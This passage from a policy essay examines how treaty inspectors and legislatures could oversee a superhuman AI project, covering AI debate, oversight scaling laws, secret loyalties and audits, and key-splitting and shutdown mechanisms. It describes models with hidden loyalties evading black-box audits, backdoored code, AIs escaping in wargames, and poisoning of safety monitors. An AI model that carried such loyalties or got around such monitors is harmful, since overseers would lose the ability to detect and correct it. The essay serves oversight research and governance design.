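None of the experiment's participants was an overseer, so any lesson for parliaments is an inference. When the director and her scientists are the only witnesses who know the project's work, members can question them but don't hear an equally informed person argue the other side. Such a hearing closely resembles consultancy and, if the experiment is a guide, could leave members more confident but no better informed. Inviting a critic would bring it closer to debate, but only if the critic had the same access to the records and comparable AI. The experiment used the same model for both debaters. A hearing in which a superhuman AI faced a much weaker opponent would fall somewhere between debate and consultancy, and nobody has measured how close it would be to either.

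### Asking several judges

Carro and colleagues produced both voting results in the table by combining the same people's answers afterwards, so the results are not independent confirmation that debate works. They do show how an assembly could benefit more from debate by combining its members' votes.

If people are each right 57.6 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 61 percent of the time and a majority of five is right 64 percent of the time. If all 120 members of the treaty assembly were this accurate and made mistakes independently, more than half of them would be right about 94 percent of the time. Real members would do much worse, because they hear the same arguments and do not decide separately.

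Weighting votes by confidence helped because confident judges were more reliable. Of all the participants who read a debate on their own question, 61 percent were right, compared with 74 percent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An assembly could therefore ask for more evidence when the majority is hesitant. It should be careful about relying on confidence after a one-sided hearing, since consultancy raised confidence without raising accuracy.

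Discussion did little to improve accuracy. Groups of people who read a debate were right 63.0 percent of the time before talking and 62.2 percent after. People who talked with two AI systems instead went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be chance. Recording members' verdicts before they talk, to protect against persuasion, would therefore sacrifice little accuracy.

### When the judge is also an AI

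An inspectorate with a million actions a day to review would want AI to judge most of the debates. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this drop could be due to chance. It also lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The AI judges already knew far more about the subjects than the human participants did, so they had less to learn from debate.

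Panels of AI judges did not reliably help, and seven judges were no better than three. When three copies of one model had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Copies in the minority tended to give way to the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of seven that mixed models from different companies, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The researchers had instructed many of these judges to start from a false belief, so the percentages measure how panels handle disagreement better than they measure how much the judges know.

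*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a form of debate in which one AI solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker AI gives the verdict. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

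In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized its objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, before relying on an AI critic, an inspectorate could easily use old cases with known answers to see whether the critic finds more errors than its inspectors do, and whether the inspectors check the critic's objections or just repeat them.

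None of these experiments reproduces the gap between people and superhuman AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the two ways researchers approximate that gap. They can hide information from the judge, which doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, or use a weaker AI as the judge, though it may be unable to follow the arguments.

### How success falls as the gap grows

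Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of the gap itself. They had many AI models play four games against one another, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight, and rated both sides on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is *d* points lower than its opponent's, its expected chance of winning is

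1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Equal ratings give a 50 percent chance. A deficit of 100 points lowers it to 36 percent, 200 points to 24 percent and 400 points to 9 percent.

Each model had a rating for each role in every game and a general rating from a website where people compare AI answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with general ability, then used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen AI's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

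| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five players find the one secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would score 50 percent in debate, so at this gap the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate, even though its figure is far higher than the other three. All four figures fall further as the gap widens, and debate's levels off at about 50 percent.

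The games differed in which side gained more from greater ability. More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them, which suggests that improving the judge is worthwhile. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more, mainly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. The games are simple, and the models only pretended to be hostile because researchers told them to, so the figures don't predict how often the treaty inspectors would succeed. They are better evidence that success depends heavily on the task, and that overseers should prefer tasks in which greater ability helps the checker more than the cheat.

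### Chains of overseers

If overseers can't check a much stronger system directly, they might work up to it in small steps. They could start with an AI they trust and use it to check a slightly stronger one. If that one passes, it checks the next, and so on until the chain reaches the project's best system.

Every link has to hold. If an early check passes a deceptive AI, that AI becomes the next checker and can approve whatever follows. Suppose there are five stages and each succeeds 90 percent of the time. The chance that all five succeed is

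0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or about 59 percent.

For the whole chain to succeed 90 percent of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 98 percent of the time. Without that improvement, if the laboratory built a new chain for its next model, the chance that both chains succeeded would be 35 percent.

The multiplication assumes that success at one stage does not change the odds of success at the next. Engels and colleagues make the same assumption and warn that real stages may depend on one another. If each stage fails 10 percent of the time but all five always fail together, because they share one blind spot, the whole chain succeeds 90 percent of the time. If no two failures coincide, it succeeds only 50 percent of the time. Overseers could not easily tell which case they were in, and a shared blind spot would be hard to notice because no stage would catch what another had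 missed.

In Engels and colleagues' model, many small stages help when the task favors the overseer over an equally capable AI. When the task favors the AI under inspection, a single stage is best, because each extra stage is another contest that the overseer will probably lose.

### Accepting a claim without seeing the reasoning

A judge can sometimes check an AI's claim without following its reasoning or trusting another AI. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person can safely accept a claim by testing only its consequences. In their example, an organizer checks a conference schedule without knowing how an AI produced it. She picks requirements at random and compares them with fixed records, accepting the schedule once enough checks have passed and rejecting it as soon as one fails.

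The treaty inspectors could treat some of the project's claims this way. Suppose the project says that two people approved each of 200 changes to a model. If 20 of the changes lacked approval, checking 27 at random would give the inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. As with random samples of the log, a single hidden exception would be much harder to find.

Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes in checking. An inspector who performs each check correctly 98 percent of the time has only a 58 percent chance of completing 27 checks without a mistake, so she might wrongly reject a true claim in up to 42 percent of cases. More checks catch more lies but also give an honest project more chances to fail by accident. Making each check smaller and easier reduces both missed lies and accidental failures. The evidence for the method is mathematical, since its simulations used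 an AI in the human's role.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses several weak overseers to restrain a stronger AI while it works. For each decision, the AI proposes a list of actions that always includes a safe one, such as doing nothing. The overseers score every action, and the more an action's scores differ from the safe action's, the more points it loses. The system increases the weight of this penalty after each violation and reduces it slightly after each clean action. With a target violation rate of 1 percent, a violation raises the weight 99 times as much as a clean action lowers it, so the weight stays steady only when one action in a hundred is a violation. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, violation rates came close to the chosen target.

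The mathematical guarantee holds even against a hostile AI, but only if someone notices each violation afterwards. If the treaty inspectors noticed only one in ten, the recorded rate could stay at 1 percent while the true rate was 10 percent. At a million actions a day, a true rate of 1 percent would still mean 10,000 violations. The method is therefore better suited to small, visible faults than to rare, secret and irreversible ones.

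### What an oversight body would need to find out

Researchers have tested these methods on factual statements, mathematics, programs, logic puzzles and games. In nearly all of these tests, someone already knew the right answer and could measure how often the judge reached it, but most questions that overseers ask don't have a known answer.

Overseers may need to judge intent. If the project chose a research problem that mainly helped one state's armed forces, they would have to decide whether the choice reflected favoritism or good science. Two AI debaters could set out the evidence on each side, perhaps better than any witness. But without a known answer, nobody can measure whether the debate made the overseers more accurate or only more certain. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible but false arguments to be harder to recognize in such subjects than in mathematics.

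They also need to find omissions. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. The same is true of an experiment that the director kept out of the log. An opponent might notice that the laboratory had been busier than its log implies, but only if it has access to evidence beyond what the project discloses, such as electricity use or chip records.

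Members also have to judge *compliance with a mandate*. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to statements that are definitely true or false, so it can cover only parts of the treaty's mandate, as with formal proof. Debate does not need such precise statements and may help members see which facts an interpretation depends on, but they would still have to decide for themselves what fairness requires.

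The treaty states could narrow this gap in the evidence before relying on any of these methods. They could write records for an imaginary laboratory, hide a known act of favoritism in some of them, and compare how often inspectors found it when helped by a debate, when helped by a single expert, and without help. The AI in the test would still be no stronger than what the states had available, but the test would at least give inspectors the kind of task they would face in a real inspection.

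No inspectorate, court or parliamentary committee appears to use AI debate, or any of the other methods described here, to check an organization. The closest official involvement is research by staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, who helped write the theory of how much of a debate a judge must read. Geoffrey Irving also worked on prover-estimator debate while he was there. That work is mainly about training AI systems to be honest rather than helping a committee question their owners. Courts have heard opposing human advocates for centuries, so debate would not be strange to them, but they would need an opposing AI that the organization under examination could not influence.

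## Whose AI the overseers would use

The treaty inspectors could get capable AI most easily from the project itself. But if they ask the project's AI whether the project has obeyed the treaty, they are still relying on the director's account. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes an extreme case in which one company's AI is so far ahead of everyone else's that people are "forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

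### Four sources of help

| Source | Capability gap | Cost | Who could tamper with it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the project's model on the inspectors' own hardware | None at delivery | Highest, because it needs powerful computers and strong protection against theft | The project, before delivery | It helps with routine questions and misses what would hurt the director |
| A rival developer's model | A few months, which could widen quickly | A commercial fee | The rival | The rival slants it, withdraws it or learns the project's secrets |
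| An open-weight model, which anyone can download | Some months | Computers, but usually no fee | Whoever trained or altered it before the download | It cannot follow the most advanced work |
| Simple tools, such as scripts that count or compare records | Irrelevant for the claims they can check | Very low | Whoever supplies the records | They cannot judge claims that nobody can state exactly |

Reading the log with AI would probably not be the main expense. Developers price AI by the token, or word fragment. If each entry and its context came to 2,000 tokens, a million entries a day would be 2 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens for a leading model, reading everything once would cost $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. An open-weight model at 50 cents per million tokens would cost a tenth of that. By comparison, sixty inspectors on $150,000 each would cost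 $9 million a year. Following up what the AI found would cost more, and a superhuman model might be far more expensive to run.

If the inspectors ran a copy of the project's model on their own hardware, the project could not read their questions or change the copy later. They could also compare the copy's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, with that of the model the project was using. Forethought recommends taking such fingerprints immediately after training and storing them in several safe places. But matching fingerprints would show only that both sides had the same model, and the project could have trained a fault into it before it was copied.

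Forethought warns that an AI could fully help the person it secretly serves while deliberately doing worse work for everyone else or misleading them. The inspectors' copy would therefore be more useful for finding leads than for clearing the project. An inspector can look up an entry it flags, but she cannot confirm its report that the other 999,999 are harmless without checking them some other way. The project could also run many more copies than the inspectors could afford, so having the same model would not make the two sides equal.

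Overseers could avoid depending on the project's AI by using a rival's model, but only while there is a rival. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, but she expects a delay of that length to matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. If research ran ten times faster, a rival three months behind would be missing two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Overseers of a treaty project that was the only one of its kind would have no rival's model to use.

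Suppliers can also get into disputes with governments. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the US defense secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. A parliament that rented its AI from one company would depend on a supplier that the executive could punish. By contrast, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the parliament has already downloaded.

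The inspectors could combine these sources, using an open-weight model to read the whole log and handle questions they didn't want the project to see. The stronger copy could explain difficult entries and suggest where to look next, and simple tools could check as many of its answers as possible. This would still leave some claims that only the copy could assess.

### What a secret loyalty is

The most worrying way to tamper with the inspectors' AI would be to give it a *secret loyalty*. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. They mention a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior alone does not show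 that anyone planned it, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes the paper, counts a model as secretly loyal only if somebody intentionally caused the loyalty.

Loyalties differ in what triggers them and in how much the model decides for itself. A narrow loyalty might make the inspectors' AI ignore any file that contains a certain phrase. With a broad loyalty, the AI might constantly look for chances to help one member state, choosing a different method in each case. Narrow loyalties give auditors very little behavior to notice, but broad ones could do much more damage.

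Today, inserting a sophisticated loyalty into an AI model without colleagues noticing would take a lot of technical work. Forethought expects this to become easier once AI does most of the research, because a director could have AI systems do the work with few people seeing it. A loyal model could then build the same loyalty into its successor. If auditors didn't examine any model until the project's tenth, the AI helping them might also be compromised.

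### Looking for one

An auditor can start by talking to the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open-weight model to favor a particular politician. The model encouraged harmful action when a user held extreme views that would help the politician, and otherwise behaved normally. In test conversations designed to trigger this behavior, it encouraged harmful action about 70 percent of the time. When the conversation concerned a different politician, it did so at most 1 percent of the time.

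Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal their loyalty, such as asking directly or writing the beginning of the answer for them. Auditors who didn't know whom the model was loyal to never succeeded, even if they knew what triggered the loyalty. When they knew the politician's name, direct questions worked in 10 to 17 percent of attempts. At 10 percent, an auditor who made 30 independent attempts would have a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But when Lamerton and Roger diluted the harmful training examples with many more ordinary ones, no method worked more than once in 30 attempts.

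The treaty inspectors would at least have ten obvious suspects: nine states and the director. Testing each suspect with 100 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. The inspectors would also need to test a model without the loyalty for comparison, because it can give loyal-looking responses too. When an automated auditor knew everything about the loyalty, the smallest model gave such responses in 40 percent of conversations, while the original version, without the loyalty training, gave them in 70 percent.

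Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a small Claude model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When one-eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations it rated most suspicious were harmful. When about 3 percent was harmful, one of the three it rated most suspicious was harmful. These numbers are small, but a single real example would be enough to start an investigation. A more sophisticated attacker might be able to use training data that looked innocent.

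They did not test methods that look inside the model, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did. *AuditBench* used 56 models with hidden behaviors, including secret loyalties to countries. An AI investigator made ten guesses about what each model was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having another AI write many different openings for the model to continue.

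Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than this, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3 percent. Sometimes the investigator did not use a tool enough, or could not tell useful evidence from noise, so a more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. Success also varied widely around the average. The investigator easily spotted some behaviors, such as flattery, because the models showed them in ordinary replies. Even the best tools added little with models that had learned their behavior from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing.

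### What auditors would need to see

So far, the evidence is stronger for giving auditors access to training data than to a model's internals, but research on methods that use the internals is at an early stage, so auditors should ask for both. Forethought also proposes giving them the training code, the code that generated the data, the full history of code changes, and other relevant logs. A loyalty might be almost undetectable in the finished model, but instilling it might require an unusual training step that someone with these records could spot.

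*Secretly Loyal AIs* points out that auditors may miss a secret loyalty because the developer's rules keep them from seeing the evidence. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought suggests that an internal team examine everything and outsiders examine what they can. This compromise would be weak for the treaty project because the director employs the internal team.

If a single project led the field, it would also be hard to find outsiders who knew enough to do the audit. Forethought warns that such a project would understand how to create and detect AI loyalties far better than anyone else, but that its own audits would be unreliable, partly because the AI doing the audit might share the loyalty it was checking for.

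The inspectors' own AI needs similar protection. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites research in which 32 harmful training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety monitor. If the inspectors trained their monitor on old logs from the project, the project would be choosing part of the monitor's training data. The inspectors should therefore write their own training examples or get them from a source outside the project.

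### Who gets early access now

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test leading models before release under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the American institute in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). As announced, the 2024 agreements covered major new models before and after release.

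Such agreements can give an institute more access than customers get. In its network test, the British institute ran OpenAI's models without their safeguards. But running a model does not let an institute examine its training data or code, and a developer can decline to renew a voluntary agreement.

An American executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives part of the government another route to advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to be covered. Developers may then let the government use a covered model, voluntarily, for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize a licensing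 requirement.

The order is mainly meant for cyber defense. Newsday quotes a White House post about it: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs a congressional group on AI, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so the government might not get access to a model that a company never meant to release.

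In July, officials finalized the framework for these previews (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The same month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies and organizations could use the newest models, which developers had previously decided themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of that report, quotes a White House official's response that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

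None of this gives legislatures anything comparable. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that might get help from covered models, but not Congress, its audit office or the courts. The order doesn't prevent officials from choosing a congressional committee as a trusted partner, but the executive would then be deciding what its own overseer could use. The NSA, which gave the surveillance court false reports about its alert list, would decide which models were covered.

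Legislatures can buy AI as ordinary customers. In September 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives announced a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant for its staff. Such a tool may be enough for summarizing a report, but it does not help much against an agency with a stronger model.

Outside auditors may soon have more access, though they would not necessarily work for the public. On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under the accord, each company developing leading models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent board members that receives the auditor's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*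 (Basu, 2026) describes this as self-regulation. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no regulator can enforce it, and it does not give Congress the auditor's reports.

### Tools for courts and legislatures

Courts and legislatures had trouble keeping up with expert agencies long before AI. Justice John Paul Stevens said of a technical case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" (quoted in Caputo, 2026). Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* calls this problem the *capability–accountability trap*. Governments need expertise to handle complicated problems, but that expertise makes their decisions harder for outsiders to check.

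A recent change to the US limit on fine particles in the air revised one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and came with a 200-page explanation. At five minutes each, reading the comments would take one person about 29 years of full-time work. Caputo proposes that courts, Congress and the public use AI to ask questions about such records and to find the assumptions on which an agency's conclusion depends. A committee's staff could ask which studies the new number was based on, which comments disputed them, and where the agency had answered those comments. The AI could give page references, so the staff could check its answers without reading the whole record.

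Agencies use AI themselves, with 3,611 uses in the federal government's 2025 inventory, including 445 that it classed as high-impact. Caputo proposes three legal changes to keep these uses open to review:

- For each AI system behind a decision, the agency would keep a dossier recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions.
- If an update changed the system enough to amount to changing the rule it applied, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure.
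- Courts would give weight to an agency's use of AI if the agency had audited it against set standards, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise.

The last change would make the choice of auditor very important, since a court that relied on a poor audit would be no better informed than Stevens was. Caputo thinks current AI could support the basic system, with testing in each field. He considers it more speculative to use AI to verify whether an agency's reasoning is right, because that depends on progress in areas such as scalable oversight.

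Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* focuses more on AI use by the military, police and intelligence services, where much of the record is secret. It notes that AI companies are badly placed to oversee this use because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data, and that legislatures often lack the access and capacity. It proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious AI behavior to an outside body, such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. Congress's Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit AI in national security.

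Forethought also suggests training lawmakers and judges to use AI, building tools for them, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress could attach some of these rules to the defense and intelligence bills it must pass every year. For the treaty project, automatic flags would be more useful if the inspectors wrote the rules that triggered them and received the flags directly. Otherwise the director could narrow the definition of "suspicious" until the inspectors received very few flags.

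AI cannot make overseers want to oversee. It could make searching for breaches quicker, so members of Congress might do more of it, but the work would still win them few votes. A majority that supports the government may not want to find anything, so Forethought expects more interest in oversight when different parties control Congress and the presidency. Rules can help a willing minority. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. The treaty assembly could similarly let a quarter of its members order a search of the project's records.

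### Sharing the strongest AI

Even a willing assembly with good tools might fail if the project's AI were far stronger than its own. To keep any small group from having sole use of the strongest capabilities, Forethought wants developers to share them with auditors, several parts of government and all the main political parties. How widely to share depends on the capability:

| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
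|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing its use |
| Cyberattack and defense | People who secure critical systems first, then others |
| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that nobody can create loyalties that others cannot detect |
| Strategy and general office work | The public if possible; otherwise employees, auditors, all parties and trusted foreign governments |

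Where sharing a capability would be too dangerous, Forethought would let the same outsiders monitor its use. This is weaker protection, because the outsiders would have to understand what they saw.

Cotra suggests going further and requiring companies to sell every model they use internally. Overseers who could afford enough computing power would then never be far behind the companies. But someone would have to verify that companies were not keeping better models for themselves, and criminals could buy the same capabilities that auditors could.

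Sharing the project's model with a limited group also raises the risk of theft. Suppose each site that holds a copy has a 2 percent chance of losing it to thieves in a given year. If each of the nine states also had a copy, there would be ten sites, and the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 percent. If the inspectors instead kept one shared copy for everyone, there would be only two sites, and the chance would be about 4 percent.

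The states could avoid extra copies by using the model on the project's own computers, but the project could then see their questions and perhaps give them a different model. A single copy under the inspectors' control looks like a better compromise. Assembly members from every party could use it with the same capabilities the director has, while the inspectors logged their requests. Members would give up some privacy, and a member investigating the inspectors would need to get access some other way.

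## Limits built into the organization's powers

Sharing the project's AI would help inspectors find breaches, but they might still find one too late. The member states could also try to make some breaches impossible by putting *structural limits* on what the organization can do. If a safe needs two keys and the manager has only one, she cannot empty it alone, even if no auditor suspects her.

### A design with nine founders

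Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is unusually concrete about such limits. In its proposal, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would found a project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Much of the design is copied from Intelsat, which states founded to own and run communications satellites. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought prefers this precedent to the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. The 2026 proposal is a work in progress, and Forethought expects many of its details to be wrong.

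Votes would be based on investment. The US would have 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would have 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies would not get votes. The US could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to amend the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

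The founders' condition, which requires the US to have the support of five other founders, could turn out to be the only real constraint. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the vote, and could reach two-thirds by itself. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' condition.

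Forethought adds physical limits in case the US ignored the votes and seized the project. Half of the computing power would be outside the US, in other founders' territory. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centers. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and it would take six founders together to decrypt them. The invented treaty project has nine member states, as Forethought's does, so the same numbers apply to it.

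| Limit | Does it work if nobody understands the AI? | What inspectors must still check | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided key | Yes | That nobody has an unencrypted copy | Key sharing is decades old; protecting weights while they run is experimental |
| Shutdown switch | Yes, once someone decides to use it | That it works and no copies run elsewhere | Operators can unplug known sites now; switches inside chips are only proposed |
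| Cap on computing | Yes, but setting the cap takes expertise | How many chips exist, where they are and what they run | Inspectors can count chips now; caps that chips enforce are only proposed |
| Ban on a use | Rarely | What people do with the AI's output | Laws and trained refusals exist; chips cannot recognize most uses |
| Expiry date | Yes, but deciding on renewal takes expertise | That the activity really stops | Common in law; only proposed for chips |
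| Separate teams | Partly, since the testers must understand it | That the teams and their AI are independent | Ordinary practice in other fields |
| Competing projects | Partly, since rivals supply the expertise | Secret cooperation, and how far one is ahead | Exists among companies now |

### How to divide a key

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Shamir showed how to split a key so that a chosen number of people can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. Suppose the key is 7 and any two states should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random number, say 3, and forms the straight line 7 + 3*x*. It calculates the line's value at *x* = 1 for the first state, *x* = 2 for the second, and so on. It then divides each value by 11 and gives the state only the remainder, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the key. The first state gets 10, the second gets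 2 (from 13) and the third gets 5 (from 16).

If the first two states combine their values, they can work out that the line's slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which is equivalent to 3 when counting only remainders after division by 11. Going back one step from the first state's value, to *x* = 0, gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. Alone, the first state knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. A key of 0 would fit with a slope of 10, a key of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possible keys. The computer was equally likely to pick any slope, so the first state learns nothing about the key.

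To require six states, the computer uses a curve with five random numbers instead of one:

key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵.

Six points determine this curve, while five leave every key equally possible. Any four states can block decryption, because the remaining five are too few. The states could get the same effect with padlocks, but they would need 126 locks and 56 keys per state.

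When a key is divided among several holders, it is useful to require fewer than all of the shares, in case some are lost. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that an association of academic cryptographers had to annul an election because it had divided the key among three trustees and required all three shares, and one trustee lost his. The association reran the vote with a rule of two out of three. If each of nine states had a 5 percent chance of losing its share, a key that needed all nine shares would have a 37 percent chance of becoming unusable, compared with less than 0.1 percent for a key that needed six.

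Forethought's key does not quite match its voting rule, because six founders could decrypt the weights without the US but could not pass a major decision without it. Shamir notes that some people can hold more shares than others, which could fix this. If the US held four shares, the others held one each and decryption took nine, the US would need five partners and the other eight could not act without it. The states could also replace all the shares regularly without changing the key, so that a thief could not combine a share stolen this year with one stolen last year.

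### Weights that are already running

A divided key protects a model in storage. To run the model in the usual way, however, the project has to decrypt the weights and load them onto its chips, and anyone who controls those machines can then copy the weights or keep using them. If six states agreed to decrypt a model for a week of tests, the key would not make the director stop after a week. If the US seized a data center where the model was running, it would not need the other founders' shares of the key.

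The weights are also exposed before anyone encrypts them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that training involves many teams, so many people have access. Anyone who copied the weights before encryption would not need the key. The states must also trust the machine that first creates and divides the key. *HE-OFT* (2026), a method for adjusting a model on several parties' private data, avoids this by having the parties generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever holds all of it.

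Researchers are working on ways to run a model without exposing it, but some of the most advanced work protects the user's questions instead of the model. *Cerium* (2025) runs large models on encrypted questions, while the server holds the weights in readable form. This would hide the inspectors' questions from the project but leave the model exposed to the country that hosts it.

*SecureRouter* (2026) protects the weights. It splits each number into two random-looking parts, as 7 might become 52 and −45, and two parties compute on the parts without combining them. It assumes that both parties follow the procedure, even if they try to learn more than they should. That assumption probably wouldn't hold for a government that has just seized a data center.

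*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a method closer to what the treaty states need. Each participant runs only one part of the model, and the parts keep changing in a coordinated way, so pieces collected at different times do not fit together. If no country hosted all the parts, seizing the American half of the computing hardware would not yield a working model. But data would have to cross borders every time the model produced an answer, and the method assumes that most participants are honest. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible".

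### Who can press the switch

Switches could cover this gap, because they act on a model that is already running. Forethought gives every founder access to them but does not specify whether one founder could use them alone. Suppose each of the nine had an independent 2 percent chance in a given year of shutting the project down wrongly, through a mistake, a hacked system or hostility. If one founder could act alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 17 percent a year. If two had to act together, it would be about 1.3 percent, but a founder that discovered a real emergency would have to convince another before it could shut the project down.

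Forethought doubts that the US would accept shutdown switches that others could use against it. Its milder alternative would give each founder a share of the chips and the power to destroy that share. No founder could shut down the whole project, and the US would keep its share running.

A switch that sends an "off" signal also fails if the director cuts the cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission:

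1. A small circuit in the chip produces a random number and sends it out.
2. The authorizers sign a license that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to the chip's allowance of operations.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works, and at zero the chip stops.

An attacker might disable one such circuit, so each chip would contain thousands, all controlling something the chip needs. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5 percent of a leading AI chip. Nobody has built this yet, and the design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion. Petrie treats a government that openly attacks chips in its possession as a harder case, which would include a US seizure.

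Licensed chips stop running unless their licenses are renewed. If six of nine states had to sign each license, any four could shut the project down by not signing. Anyone who stole enough signing keys could keep the chips running forever, and anyone who destroyed the keys could disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests licenses that last several days, so that a broken connection does not cause a shutdown, but this would also let a rogue director keep using the chips for several days after the states stopped signing.

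### Cutting the power, and copies elsewhere

The states could in principle cut off the laboratory's electricity, but this may not work quickly. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that American officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. In two recent events, backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid. An order to the operator might have to go through a court. These legal findings concern private companies in one country, and a treaty could establish the authority to cut power in advance. Backup generators would still help a disobedient director keep the laboratory running.

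A shutdown is easy to verify at a known site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests measuring a data center's power use, checking its backup supply and perhaps using thermal images, none of which requires access to the model. The states should keep hospital records and other essential services out of the data center so that a shutdown doesn't disrupt them.

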